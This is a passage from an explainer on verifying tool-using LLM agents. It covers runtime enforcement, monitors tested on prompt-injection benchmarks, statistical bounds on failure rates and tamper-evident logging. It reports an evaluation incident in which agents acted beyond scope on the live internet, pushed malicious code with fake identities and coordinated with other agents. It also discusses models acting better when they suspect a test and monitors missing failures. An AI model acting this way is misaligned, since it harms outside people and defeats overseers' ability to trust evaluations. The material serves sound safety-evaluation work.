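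How Agent-C gets a different call from the model depends on whether the model is open. With an open model, Agent-C controls the choice of tokens, so it can back up to the start of the call and let the model continue differently. Companies that host their models don't reveal all the token probabilities, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. Both methods enforce the same rules, but backing up takes less computation. It also worked better for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which completed 42.1% of retail tasks with backing up and 36.5% with repeated prompting.

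Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where an LLM plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 hostile tasks to each set, in which the customer wants something that the policy forbids, such as cancelling someone else's order. With Agent-C, all five models followed the policy in 100% of runs, on ordinary and hostile tasks alike. These are the results for four of the models on the ordinary retail tasks:

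| Model | Followed policy, without Agent-C | Followed policy and completed task, without Agent-C | Followed policy and completed task, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |

On the hostile retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. But tasks took longer with Agent-C, and Qwen3-32B's average on ordinary tasks rose from 333 seconds to 480.

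If the same formal rules decide which calls go ahead and which runs count as compliant, the 100% mainly shows that the software works. The rules may still fail to capture the written policy, because of the translation problem described in the previous section. The last column is more informative because it shows that strict enforcement need not make an agent less useful. A model that gets another try after a rejected call can often find an acceptable one.

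Agent-C's guarantee also has two gaps that matter for the shop. First, the main theorem covers only runs that end normally. If the LLM ends the conversation while an After rule is still waiting for a call, Agent-C can't make that call itself, so it ends the run with an error and the rule stays unmet. Second, the proof assumes that nothing else changes the database during a run. A customer with two chat windows violates that assumption, so the shop would still need its database lock.

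### What the trace records

Agent-C could look up whatever its rules mentioned, but a monitor that works from a recording has only what someone chose to record. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They ran an existing monitor, MonPoly, on recorded runs from security benchmarks, without running any agent. One benchmark, AgentDojo, has about 36,700 recorded runs, many with an attacker's instructions planted in something the agent reads, such as an email. Another, STAC, has 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless but the calls do damage together.

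The monitor checked five general rules, each forbidding the agent from taking one kind of risky action without earlier approval: deleting things, turning off protections, paying money, sending data out, or changing a device's settings. It flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains. For AgentDojo, the main figures come from 6,899 runs of one model, GPT-4o. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the runs with no attack.

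That is far too many false alarms for a monitor that blocks actions. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 400 would be real at these rates. Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules for picking out runs for human review, not for blocking.

The monitor flagged harmless runs because the AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals. Each run has a single user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve anything. "No payment without approval" then becomes "no payment", and the monitor flags honest payments along with fraudulent ones. In the banking tasks, it caught 97.4% of the successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs, and a list of risky tool names would have done just as well. The logic didn't cause the problem. On the STAC chains, MonPoly and three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked proof of correctness,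 flagged exactly the same 347.

Results improved when the recording contained data that a rule could use. AgentDojo's banking runs include account records, so Kekatos and colleagues could write a narrower rule that flags a payment only if the payee hasn't appeared in those records earlier in the run. Compared with flagging every payment, this cut false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The researchers could not test rules with time limits, such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old", on any of the recordings because none had timestamps, so they wrote their own logs to test them.

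Someone also has to decide how to classify each recorded action. The study sorted tools by keywords in their names. At first, the keyword "ack", for "acknowledge", also matched "Slack", so the monitor classified ordinary Slack calls as approvals. Fixing this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Missing approvals are an avoidable flaw of these benchmarks. The policy in τ-bench tells the agent to ask before it changes anything, but only 52.5% of recorded runs contained a clear approval from the customer before the change. A company that wants to monitor rules about approval should design the conversation so that the customer can give approval, and then record it.

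### The verifier tax

Blocking an action doesn't complete the task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens after a block, using τ-bench and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. A checker reviewed each proposed action, and the agent could revise a rejected one. The checker was the same LLM with a different prompt, not a formal monitor. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs.

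The checker caught at most 94% of the proposals that broke the policy. But when its prompt included the policy rules, the agents completed between 0% and 4.7% of tasks both correctly and safely. Checking also multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8. Dantas and colleagues call the gap between blocking violations and completing tasks safely the most consequential finding in the enforcement literature, and summarise it as "enforcement reduces" safe success.

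The study's figures don't support that summary. Without a checker, the agents safely completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks. Adding the checker left this share unchanged in one of the four combinations of model and task set and raised it slightly in the other three. So the checker does require extra computation, but blocking didn't cause the low rate of safe success.

A single miss spoils a whole run, which partly explains how a checker could catch 94% of bad proposals and still leave almost no safe runs. But it can't fully explain the results. With GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, about one successful run in 36 was safe. If the checker missed each bad proposal independently with probability 6%, a typical run would need almost 60 bad proposals to produce that ratio, but a run had at most 45 proposals, with three in each of 15 turns. More likely, the checker and the final audit counted different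 things. By far the most common violation in those runs was an invented customer or order number, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that a checker that only reads text struggles to tell whether a number came from an earlier result. They recommend ordinary code that rejects any identifier the agent hasn't received from a tool.

Agent-C's experiments give better evidence about the tax because they compare several kinds of checker on the same tasks. One checker, DynaGuard, is an LLM that judges each call against the written policy. It lowered the share of retail tasks that Qwen3-32B completed within the policy from 25.5% to 9.6%, and also lowered the share for the two smaller Qwen models. On airline tasks, the share stayed about level or rose. Agent-C's exact rules raised the share for every model on both sets of tasks. The tax therefore seems to depend on how accurate the checker is and on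 what the agent can do after a rejection.

A simulation of military medical evacuations supports the same conclusion. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) tested each call on a copy of the simulated world and let it take effect only if the result broke no rule. Of the missions in which a call was refused, four in five still reached an outcome that complied with the rules.

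Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low", the bottom of their four-level scale, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. They chose this rating because the evidence comes from one study in one narrow domain, with no confidence interval for the headline figures. They give the same rating to the claim that runtime enforcement achieves 100% compliance. A buyer shouldn't expect either number to hold for another agent.

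### Certification or explanation?

A monitor checks a single run, as an investigator does, but against a rule set before the run, like the specification in a proof. Whether monitoring helps to certify an agent or to explain it depends mostly on whether the monitor can block actions that break the rule.

A blocking monitor is part of the envelope. If every action has to pass through it, a developer can certify before deployment that no run of the agent and monitor together breaks the rule. This universal claim needs a proof like the one with 22 states. The proof must show that the monitor detects every relevant action, classifies it correctly, and can stop a forbidden one in time. Agent-C's theorem is an example. Like other proofs about the envelope, it stays valid when the LLM changes.

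A monitor that only reports can't support this claim, because it detects a violation only when the harm happens. Its verdicts on many runs can still help estimate how often the agent breaks the rule.

A verdict such as "violated at step 3" is a good start for an explanation because it identifies which rule the agent broke and when, and it doesn't vary. Xiao and colleagues use the same automaton to block live actions and to score recorded runs. They show that for safety properties the live and recorded results agree, as long as the rule's assumptions about the agent's surroundings hold. An outsider with the rule and a complete recording can therefore check the shop's verdict independently.

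An operator can also fully explain a monitor's refusals. If the monitor blocks a refund, the shop can add a passed check to the recorded run and apply the automaton again. The automaton then allows the refund, which shows that the missing check caused the refusal. In the evacuation simulation, each refusal came with the policy clause and the evidence behind it. But none of this explains why the LLM proposed a refund before the customer had passed a check. The automaton would give the same verdict whether the customer had tricked the model, the instructions were unclear, or the software had happened to draw an unlikely token.

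## Estimating how often an agent fails from sampled runs

A monitor's verdict covers one run, but a developer can count the failures across thousands of runs to support a claim about how often the agent fails. This requires no proof about the model or its envelope. Even if the count is zero, as the developer hopes, it supports a weaker claim than most people expect.

### What a clean test supports

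Suppose the shop runs the refund agent n times and no run breaks a rule. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The shop can rule out any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

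p ≈ 3/n

With 30,000 clean runs, the shop can therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, a million requests would still produce about 100 failures, and this test can't distinguish that from zero.

If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000 or higher, a test of this size would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures, so a company that tests 20 bad versions may well see one of them pass. The 5% is not the probability that a version that passed is bad.

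A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1 in 6,300 for 30,000 runs. The other 29,999 runs can't be kept as evidence once the fault is fixed, because they came from the old agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure.

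The buyer in the first section wanted at most one missed identity check in 100,000 runs. To show this, the agent must complete 300,000 runs without missing a check. At one minute per run, that would take one copy of the agent 208 days, or 100 copies running in parallel about two days.

### Statistical model checking

If the shop keeps testing until the results look good, a bad agent gets extra chances to pass. Statistical model checking includes a sound way to decide when to stop. A program draws runs at random, a monitor checks each one against a formal rule, and a statistical test determines whether the verdicts support the claim. Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons proposed a version in 2002, based on a sequential test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s.

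To use it, the shop names an acceptable failure rate, say 1 in 10,000, and an unacceptable one, say 1 in 1,000. It also chooses how often it will tolerate a wrong decision, say 5% of the time in either direction. The program keeps a score, which starts at zero and changes after every run:

- A clean run adds ln(0.9999/0.999), or about 0.0009.
- A failed run adds ln(0.0001/0.001), or about −2.3.

The agent passes when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, and fails when it reaches −2.94. An agent that never breaks the rule passes after about 3,270 runs. Each violation adds about 2,560 clean runs to that total, and an agent that breaks the rule twice in the first 1,800 runs fails. Very bad agents therefore fail quickly, which saves money.

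The program only has to hold one run in memory at a time, so state explosion is not a problem. It can also sample the real agent instead of a simplified description. But precise estimates require many runs. Estimating a rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes at most about 18,400 runs, however large the system is. Estimating it to within a hundredth of a percentage point by the same method takes 184 million.

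The program also needs a probability for every choice in a run, including the customer's. If the simulated customers never ask to retry a failed identity check, sampling will miss the 17.4% worst case calculated earlier, and sampling more runs will only make the shop more confident in an estimate that is too low.

### Using evidence from before the test

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for each possible failure rate, called the prior, and updates it with the test results. If the shop begins by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the 95% bound after n clean runs is again about 3/n. The same prior gives a simple formula for the future. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are also clean is

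(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 30,000 clean runs, this is 50% for the next 30,000 runs and only 3% for the next million.

The shop usually knows more than that, however. It may have a proof that the refund tool rejects unchecked customers, and be 90% confident that the proof's assumptions hold. Write θ for this confidence that the true rate is zero. To be cautious, the shop can put the remaining probability on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, because among the rates it wants to rule out, a clean test has the most trouble exposing the lowest one. After n clean runs, the probability that the agent is bad is

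(1 − θ)x / (θ + (1 − θ)x), where x = 0.9999ⁿ

This falls to 5% after about 7,500 clean runs if θ = 90%, but only after about 29,400 if θ = 50%, which is almost as many as with no prior evidence. A proof can therefore replace much of the testing, but only if the shop has good reason to trust the proof's assumptions.

An optimistic prior can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the shop assigns a 50% probability to a failure rate of zero and spreads the rest evenly between 0 and 1. After 18 clean runs, it would be 95% sure that the agent never fails. The even spread assumes that a flawed agent probably fails often, so a few clean runs seem to rule out flaws. But the flaws that remain after development mostly cause rare failures. A buyer who receives a Bayesian figure should also ask for the prior.

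### Rates too low to test

Some systems need far lower failure rates than a refund agent. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But to support a claim that a system meets this requirement, testers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one copy.

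Butler and Finelli made the same argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour flight. A tester running 10,000 copies continuously would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. A flight-control program that reads its inputs ten times a second reads them 360,000 times on such a flight, so its failure probability per reading has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

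Reliability growth models are meant to do better by extrapolating from the faults that engineers have already fixed. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program from an earlier experiment. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The rarest faults take longest to find and contribute least to the failure rate. In the test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

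Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of 3/n, showing that self-driving cars have no higher death rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. The company would have replaced the software many times by then.

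Butler and Finelli found that these limits are less severe for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough to see a failure at their target rate. A refund agent takes longer to test, but a company can run many copies at once. If each test run costs 10p, supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 costs £3,000, and 1 in a million costs £300,000. A rate of 1 in a billion would cost £300 million, more than most shops would spend on testing a refund agent.

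### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A tester can learn more from each test by measuring how close the agent came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another try. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. This probability is very low for most queries, so the risk in a large deployment comes mainly from the few worst ones.

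Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for the worst queries, −ln Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by about the same factor. The numbers below apply this to the refund agent, with invented measurements and a factor of 0.75:

| Worst message in | −ln Q(n) | Chance of skipping the check | Source |
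|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |

The shop would learn from 1,000 messages that a deployment with 100,000 messages will probably include one that makes the agent fail about 2% of the time. The actual method fits its line to the ten highest measurements instead of two.

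Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of settings, they report that 72% were this close but that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which makes a model look safer than it is.

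Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a developer can calculate without generating any text. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases when the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Other experiments covered power-seeking and self-preservation, but only through multiple-choice questions.

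The calculation has no such shortcut for an agent, because a run includes many model outputs and tool results. Measuring a 1-in-10,000 chance for a single message takes tens of thousands of runs, and 1,000 messages would take tens of millions. The forecast reduces the number of messages the shop has to think of, but not the number of runs. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by stopping early on queries that look safe. They tested only deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, and they drew both sets of queries from the same source. A fraudster who adapts to the agent would violate the same-source condition.

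Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by deliberately making failures more common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering the model's internal activity until it gives harmful answers more often. The method then counts each harmful answer for less, according to how much likelier the alteration made it, so an answer made 1,000 times likelier counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. It works on one query at a time and requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have.

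In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) work through increasing levels of severity without needing access to the model's internals. Their program tries a set of prompts, keeps the worst tenth, generates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats the process on those. Three rounds lead to behaviour that about one prompt in 1,000 would cause. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same kind of decomposition to study probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

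Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they measured excessive length and repetition in answers, which vary by degree. Skipping an identity check is a yes-or-no event, so the shop would first need a score for how close the agent came to skipping it. Eshra and colleagues also generated their prompts from a mathematical formula instead of taking them from users, and they say the results do not estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. Like the importance-sampling work, their study offers another way to reach rare failures. It does not test the 2025 forecasts, which nobody appears to have checked against a real deployment.

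### The July 2026 evaluation

The bound of 3/n holds only if the runs are independent, the tests resemble real use, the agent does not change, and it behaves the same way when it suspects a test. These conditions are hard to satisfy, and an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, shows how each can fail.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs from that July in which seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure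 the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

One run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for the other 17, in the nine remaining runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count. AISI ran Mythos 5 43 times and Sol 35 times, so the standard calculation, which assumes independent runs, gives:

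- Mythos 5: 9 of 43, or 21%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 36%.
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35, or 2.9%, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 15%.

The other five models had 44 clean runs between them, or about nine each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, so there are too few runs to show that any of these models rarely fails.

### Runs that affect one another

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because the 19 actions aren't separate pieces of evidence. AISI describes them as a few connected behaviours, mostly from a single line of activity. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them.

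Suppose these connections left Mythos 5 with the equivalent of only ten independent runs, two of them affected. The rate would still be about 20%, but the interval would be 2.5% to 56%. The comparison between models is also in doubt. *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, from the security newsletter Risky Bulletin, suggests that Sol probably found what Mythos 5 had left behind. If so, Sol's one affected run might not have happened without Mythos 5.

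Tests can be dependent even when the agents have no contact with each other. If the shop gets its 30,000 runs by replaying 300 scripted customers 100 times each, it learns a lot about those 300 conversations. But if the conversation largely determines whether the agent fails, the shop has only 300 independent tests, so the bound for a new customer is 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. Failures in deployment may also come in clusters, because a fraudster who finds a message that works can send it again or share it.

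### Tests that differ from use

In some of the 122 runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions, but some agents misbehaved even with the right instructions. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 therefore combines results from faulty and correct prompts. If half its prompts had been faulty, for example, rates of 35% on the faulty prompts and 7% on the correct ones would average to 21%.

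Neither figure would apply to ordinary customers, who get the model with its filters on. AISI stopped the evaluation because its security team had noticed strange traffic, and people now quote the results because something went wrong. Evaluations picked for this reason tend to have higher failure rates than average.

For the shop, the most realistic tests are copies of past conversations, but these don't include future frauds. OpenAI has a method for estimating how often models misbehave in conversations like those in deployment, but Eshra and colleagues note that it also loses precision when the behaviour is rare.

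### Agents that change

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models. It acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models became more capable. The old evidence was about agents less able to set up accounts and pursue a plan for hours.

Failure rates can differ widely between versions of a model. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, an AISI study that also looked for the causes of the incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July challenge and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

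The strict response is to start the count again with every new version, which unannounced updates to hosted models can make impossible.

### Agents that suspect a test

Järviniemi and colleagues warn against reading the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 as progress. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would misbehave, in only 2% of its runs, while Anthropic's newer models did so much more often. The newer models may be better behaved or just better at recognising when they are being tested.

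Testing can greatly understate the failure rate of an agent that behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 of every 1,000 runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs and never in deployment, its failure rate in testing is 1 in 20,000. A test of 30,000 runs then has a 22% chance of showing no failures, which would support a rate below 1 in 10,000, or at most 100 failures in a million uses. In deployment, the agent would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. A larger test would not correct this, because it would still estimate the rate of 1 in 20,000.

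Suspicion can also push the rate up, because an agent that believes its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid in the real world. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may be higher than it would be on a real network. The July runs are hard to interpret for the same reason. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that GitHub was probably real, yet it seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes at length in *Incident Report*, leaves open how far the model recognised that its targets were real people.

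More realistic tests would help, as would checking the agent's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. But an agent can also behave differently in tests and deployment without suspecting anything. In separate work on whether models sabotage safety research, AISI noted that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success. Tests will rarely reveal this behaviour if they give the model few such opportunities.

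### Failures that nobody finds

The calculations so far also assume that someone notices every failure. AISI discovered the July incident because one agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, which triggered a general security alert. Staff went through all 122 runs only after that alert.

Anthropic had a similar problem with its own evaluations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This found the same four cases and no others as serious.

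If a reviewer catches only a fraction d of failures, the bound after a test with no detected failures rises from 3/n to 3/(dn). With d at 80%, the bound from the shop's 30,000 runs is 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. But someone also has to estimate d, usually by checking whether the reviewer finds known failures. Anthropic's larger search found all four of its known cases, but a search that catches only 47% of cases would find all four one time in 20.

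## Recording a run and replaying it

An investigator who suspects that a run went wrong has to find the run, establish what the agent did in it, and repeat it. A record good enough for one of these tasks can be useless for another. The operator has to decide in advance what to save, because much of the information disappears when the run ends.

### What the shop has to save

Suppose a customer complains that a £60 refund for their order went to a stranger. If the refund tool stores a run number with every payment, the shop can find the run by looking up the order. If it doesn't, staff have to search the chats, and a shop that handles a million requests a year has about 19,000 to search for each week.

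To establish what happened, the shop needs more than the chat transcript. The agent can write "I have checked your identity" without running the check, so the shop needs the identity tool's own log entry, including the result. It needs a record of the permissions that applied at that moment, because a manager may have switched the check off for an hour. It also needs exact times, because only they would show that two copies of the agent had both read the customer's total before either paid.

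Repeating the run takes the most information, because the shop has to recreate everything that affected the model's output. With random sampling, this includes the seed, the number that determines the software's random draws.

| What to save | In the refund agent | Tasks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Run, customer, order and payment numbers | Finding |
| Times | When each copy read the total and when it paid | Finding, establishing |
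| Permissions | The refund limit and the version of the refund tool | Establishing, repeating |
| Tool calls and results | The outcome of the identity check, the amount paid | Establishing, repeating |
| Full context | The shop's instructions and all other text the model received | Establishing, repeating |
| Model version and settings | The exact weights and the temperature | Establishing, repeating |
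| Sampling seed | The number behind the random draws | Repeating |
| Serving software and hardware | The program and chips that ran the model | Repeating |

The full context is easy to record incorrectly because many harnesses shorten a long conversation before sending it to the model. The text the model received may then differ from the chat on the customer's screen. If the harness cut the line that reported a failed identity check, anyone who read only the chat would be unable to explain the refund.

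A company that uses a hosted model can save most of this itself, but it depends on the provider for the exact weights, the serving software and often the seed. It can therefore establish what its agent did even if it can't repeat the run.

### Why a replay can fail without random sampling

At temperature zero the software makes no random draws, so the seed no longer matters. A replay can still fail because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

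In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that a model's outputs vary mainly because the server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the set of requests keeps changing. A large model performs billions of additions for every token, and a common explanation for the variation is that a chip's parallel cores finish, and so add their results, in an unpredictable order. This is not the main cause, because a typical server produces the same outputs every time when given exactly the same set of requests.

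When the batch is large, each core can add up the numbers for one request from start to finish. When the batch is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results. So the order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. The shop can't record this, because it doesn't know who else was using the server.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of being identical. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

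The researchers then rewrote the operations that involve sums so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the fix. Improving one component cut this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than normal. The researchers had put little effort into speed, so later versions may be faster. But an operator has to accept the slowdown on every run to be able to repeat the few that go wrong. Even with the fix, the outputs may change if the operator moves to a different chip or software version.

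Rounding also matters when random sampling is on. Suppose the software issues a refund if its random draw falls below the probability that the model gives to "refund". If that probability is 0.30001 in the original run and 0.29999 in the replay, a draw of 0.3 leads to a refund in the original run but not in the replay. Such mismatches are rare, but they become more likely over a long run. If each step of a 20-step run matches the original 99% of the time, the whole run matches only 82% of the time.

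### Stored outputs and recomputed outputs

The shop can avoid the problem by replaying stored outputs instead of running the model. The harness reads each saved model output and tool result from the record and repeats the same steps. This always works, takes almost no compute, and doesn't require the model's weights.

Replaying a run is also a good way to test a repair to the envelope. Suppose the shop adds the identity check to its refund tool after the complaint. The shop can feed the stored run to the new tool and confirm that it rejects the £60 refund. But the replay is no longer informative after the rejection. The next stored output might be "Your refund is on its way", which the model wrote after a successful payment. The record doesn't show what the model would have written if the refund had been rejected.

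To find out, the shop has to recompute, which means sending the saved context to the model for new output. It should use the saved tool results or a simulated payment service, because calling the real refund tool would pay the stranger another £60.

An auditor can also test the record by recomputing the output. If the serving software is deterministic and the auditor has the same weights, settings and seed, the model should produce exactly the saved text. A mismatch then means that someone changed the text or that the record lists the wrong model or settings. On an ordinary server, a mismatch is only weak evidence of a problem, because accurate records can also fail the test. For an auditor, this may be the best reason to use deterministic software.

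### Records that nobody can quietly change

A shop that faces a lawsuit has a reason to edit its logs, and a customer has no way to tell whether it did. Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a remedy for automated decisions in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). The organisation publishes a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, before anyone disputes a decision. A simple version uses a hash function H, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters:

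c = H(record, k)

Here k is a long random number that the shop keeps secret, so nobody can discover the record by guessing its contents and comparing hashes. The shop gives c to an outsider immediately. If there is a dispute, the shop reveals the record and k, and anyone can recompute c. Finding a different record that gives the same c is practically impossible.

Kroll and colleagues wanted organisations to commit to their decision rule in advance as well, and to fix the source of any random choices. Otherwise the organiser of a lottery could draw again until the person they favoured won. They also proposed zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that the committed rule produced a given decision without revealing the rule. The refund agent would need deterministic serving software for this to work. If the same model, input and seed can lead to two different outputs, a shop could run the agent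 twice and keep the output it preferred.

For a run with many steps, the shop can link the entries in a chain. Write eᵢ for the entry at step i and hᵢ for its hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Each hash depends on its own entry and all the entries before it. If someone changes step 5 of a 12-step run, every hash from the fifth to the twelfth changes. An auditor who received h₁₂ when the run ended will notice the change, even if they never saw the conversation.

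If the agent's software wrote a false entry at step 5, the chain of hashes protects that entry too. The chain also doesn't reveal a run that the shop never logged, unless the runs have consecutive numbers or an outside record, such as a bank statement, shows a payment without a matching run.

Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026), in *No Certificate, No Execution*, propose writing the record before the agent acts. The agent submits a "trace" of what it intends to do, with the evidence and approvals that support it. For the £60 refund, the trace would include the customer, the amount, the entry for the passed identity check, the running total and the version of the shop's rules. A separate checker compares the trace with the rules and issues a certificate, rejects the trace, or passes it to a stronger checker, such as a member of staff. The payment goes ahead only with a certificate, and the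 completed trace becomes the audit record.

Their example of why the checker needs the whole trace is a rule that allows five queries to a protected database. An agent that makes six queries breaks the rule, although each query is allowed on its own. The shop's £100 limit works the same way.

Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove that every run under this system is permissible. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. They assume that the checker never certifies an impermissible trace, that nothing runs without a certificate, and that the actual run matches the certified one. If the run departs from its plan, the system must stop, undo the step or call for help before any irreversible action. This last condition is hard to meet for payments, because if the payment company processes the £60 twice, the mismatch appears only after the money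 has gone.

Most agents also choose each step after seeing the result of the last, so the shop would have to certify the run piece by piece. This would resemble a blocking monitor such as Agent-C, but it would also save the evidence behind each approval. An investigator could then look up why the tool allowed the refund, including which version of the rules it applied, instead of working this out months later.

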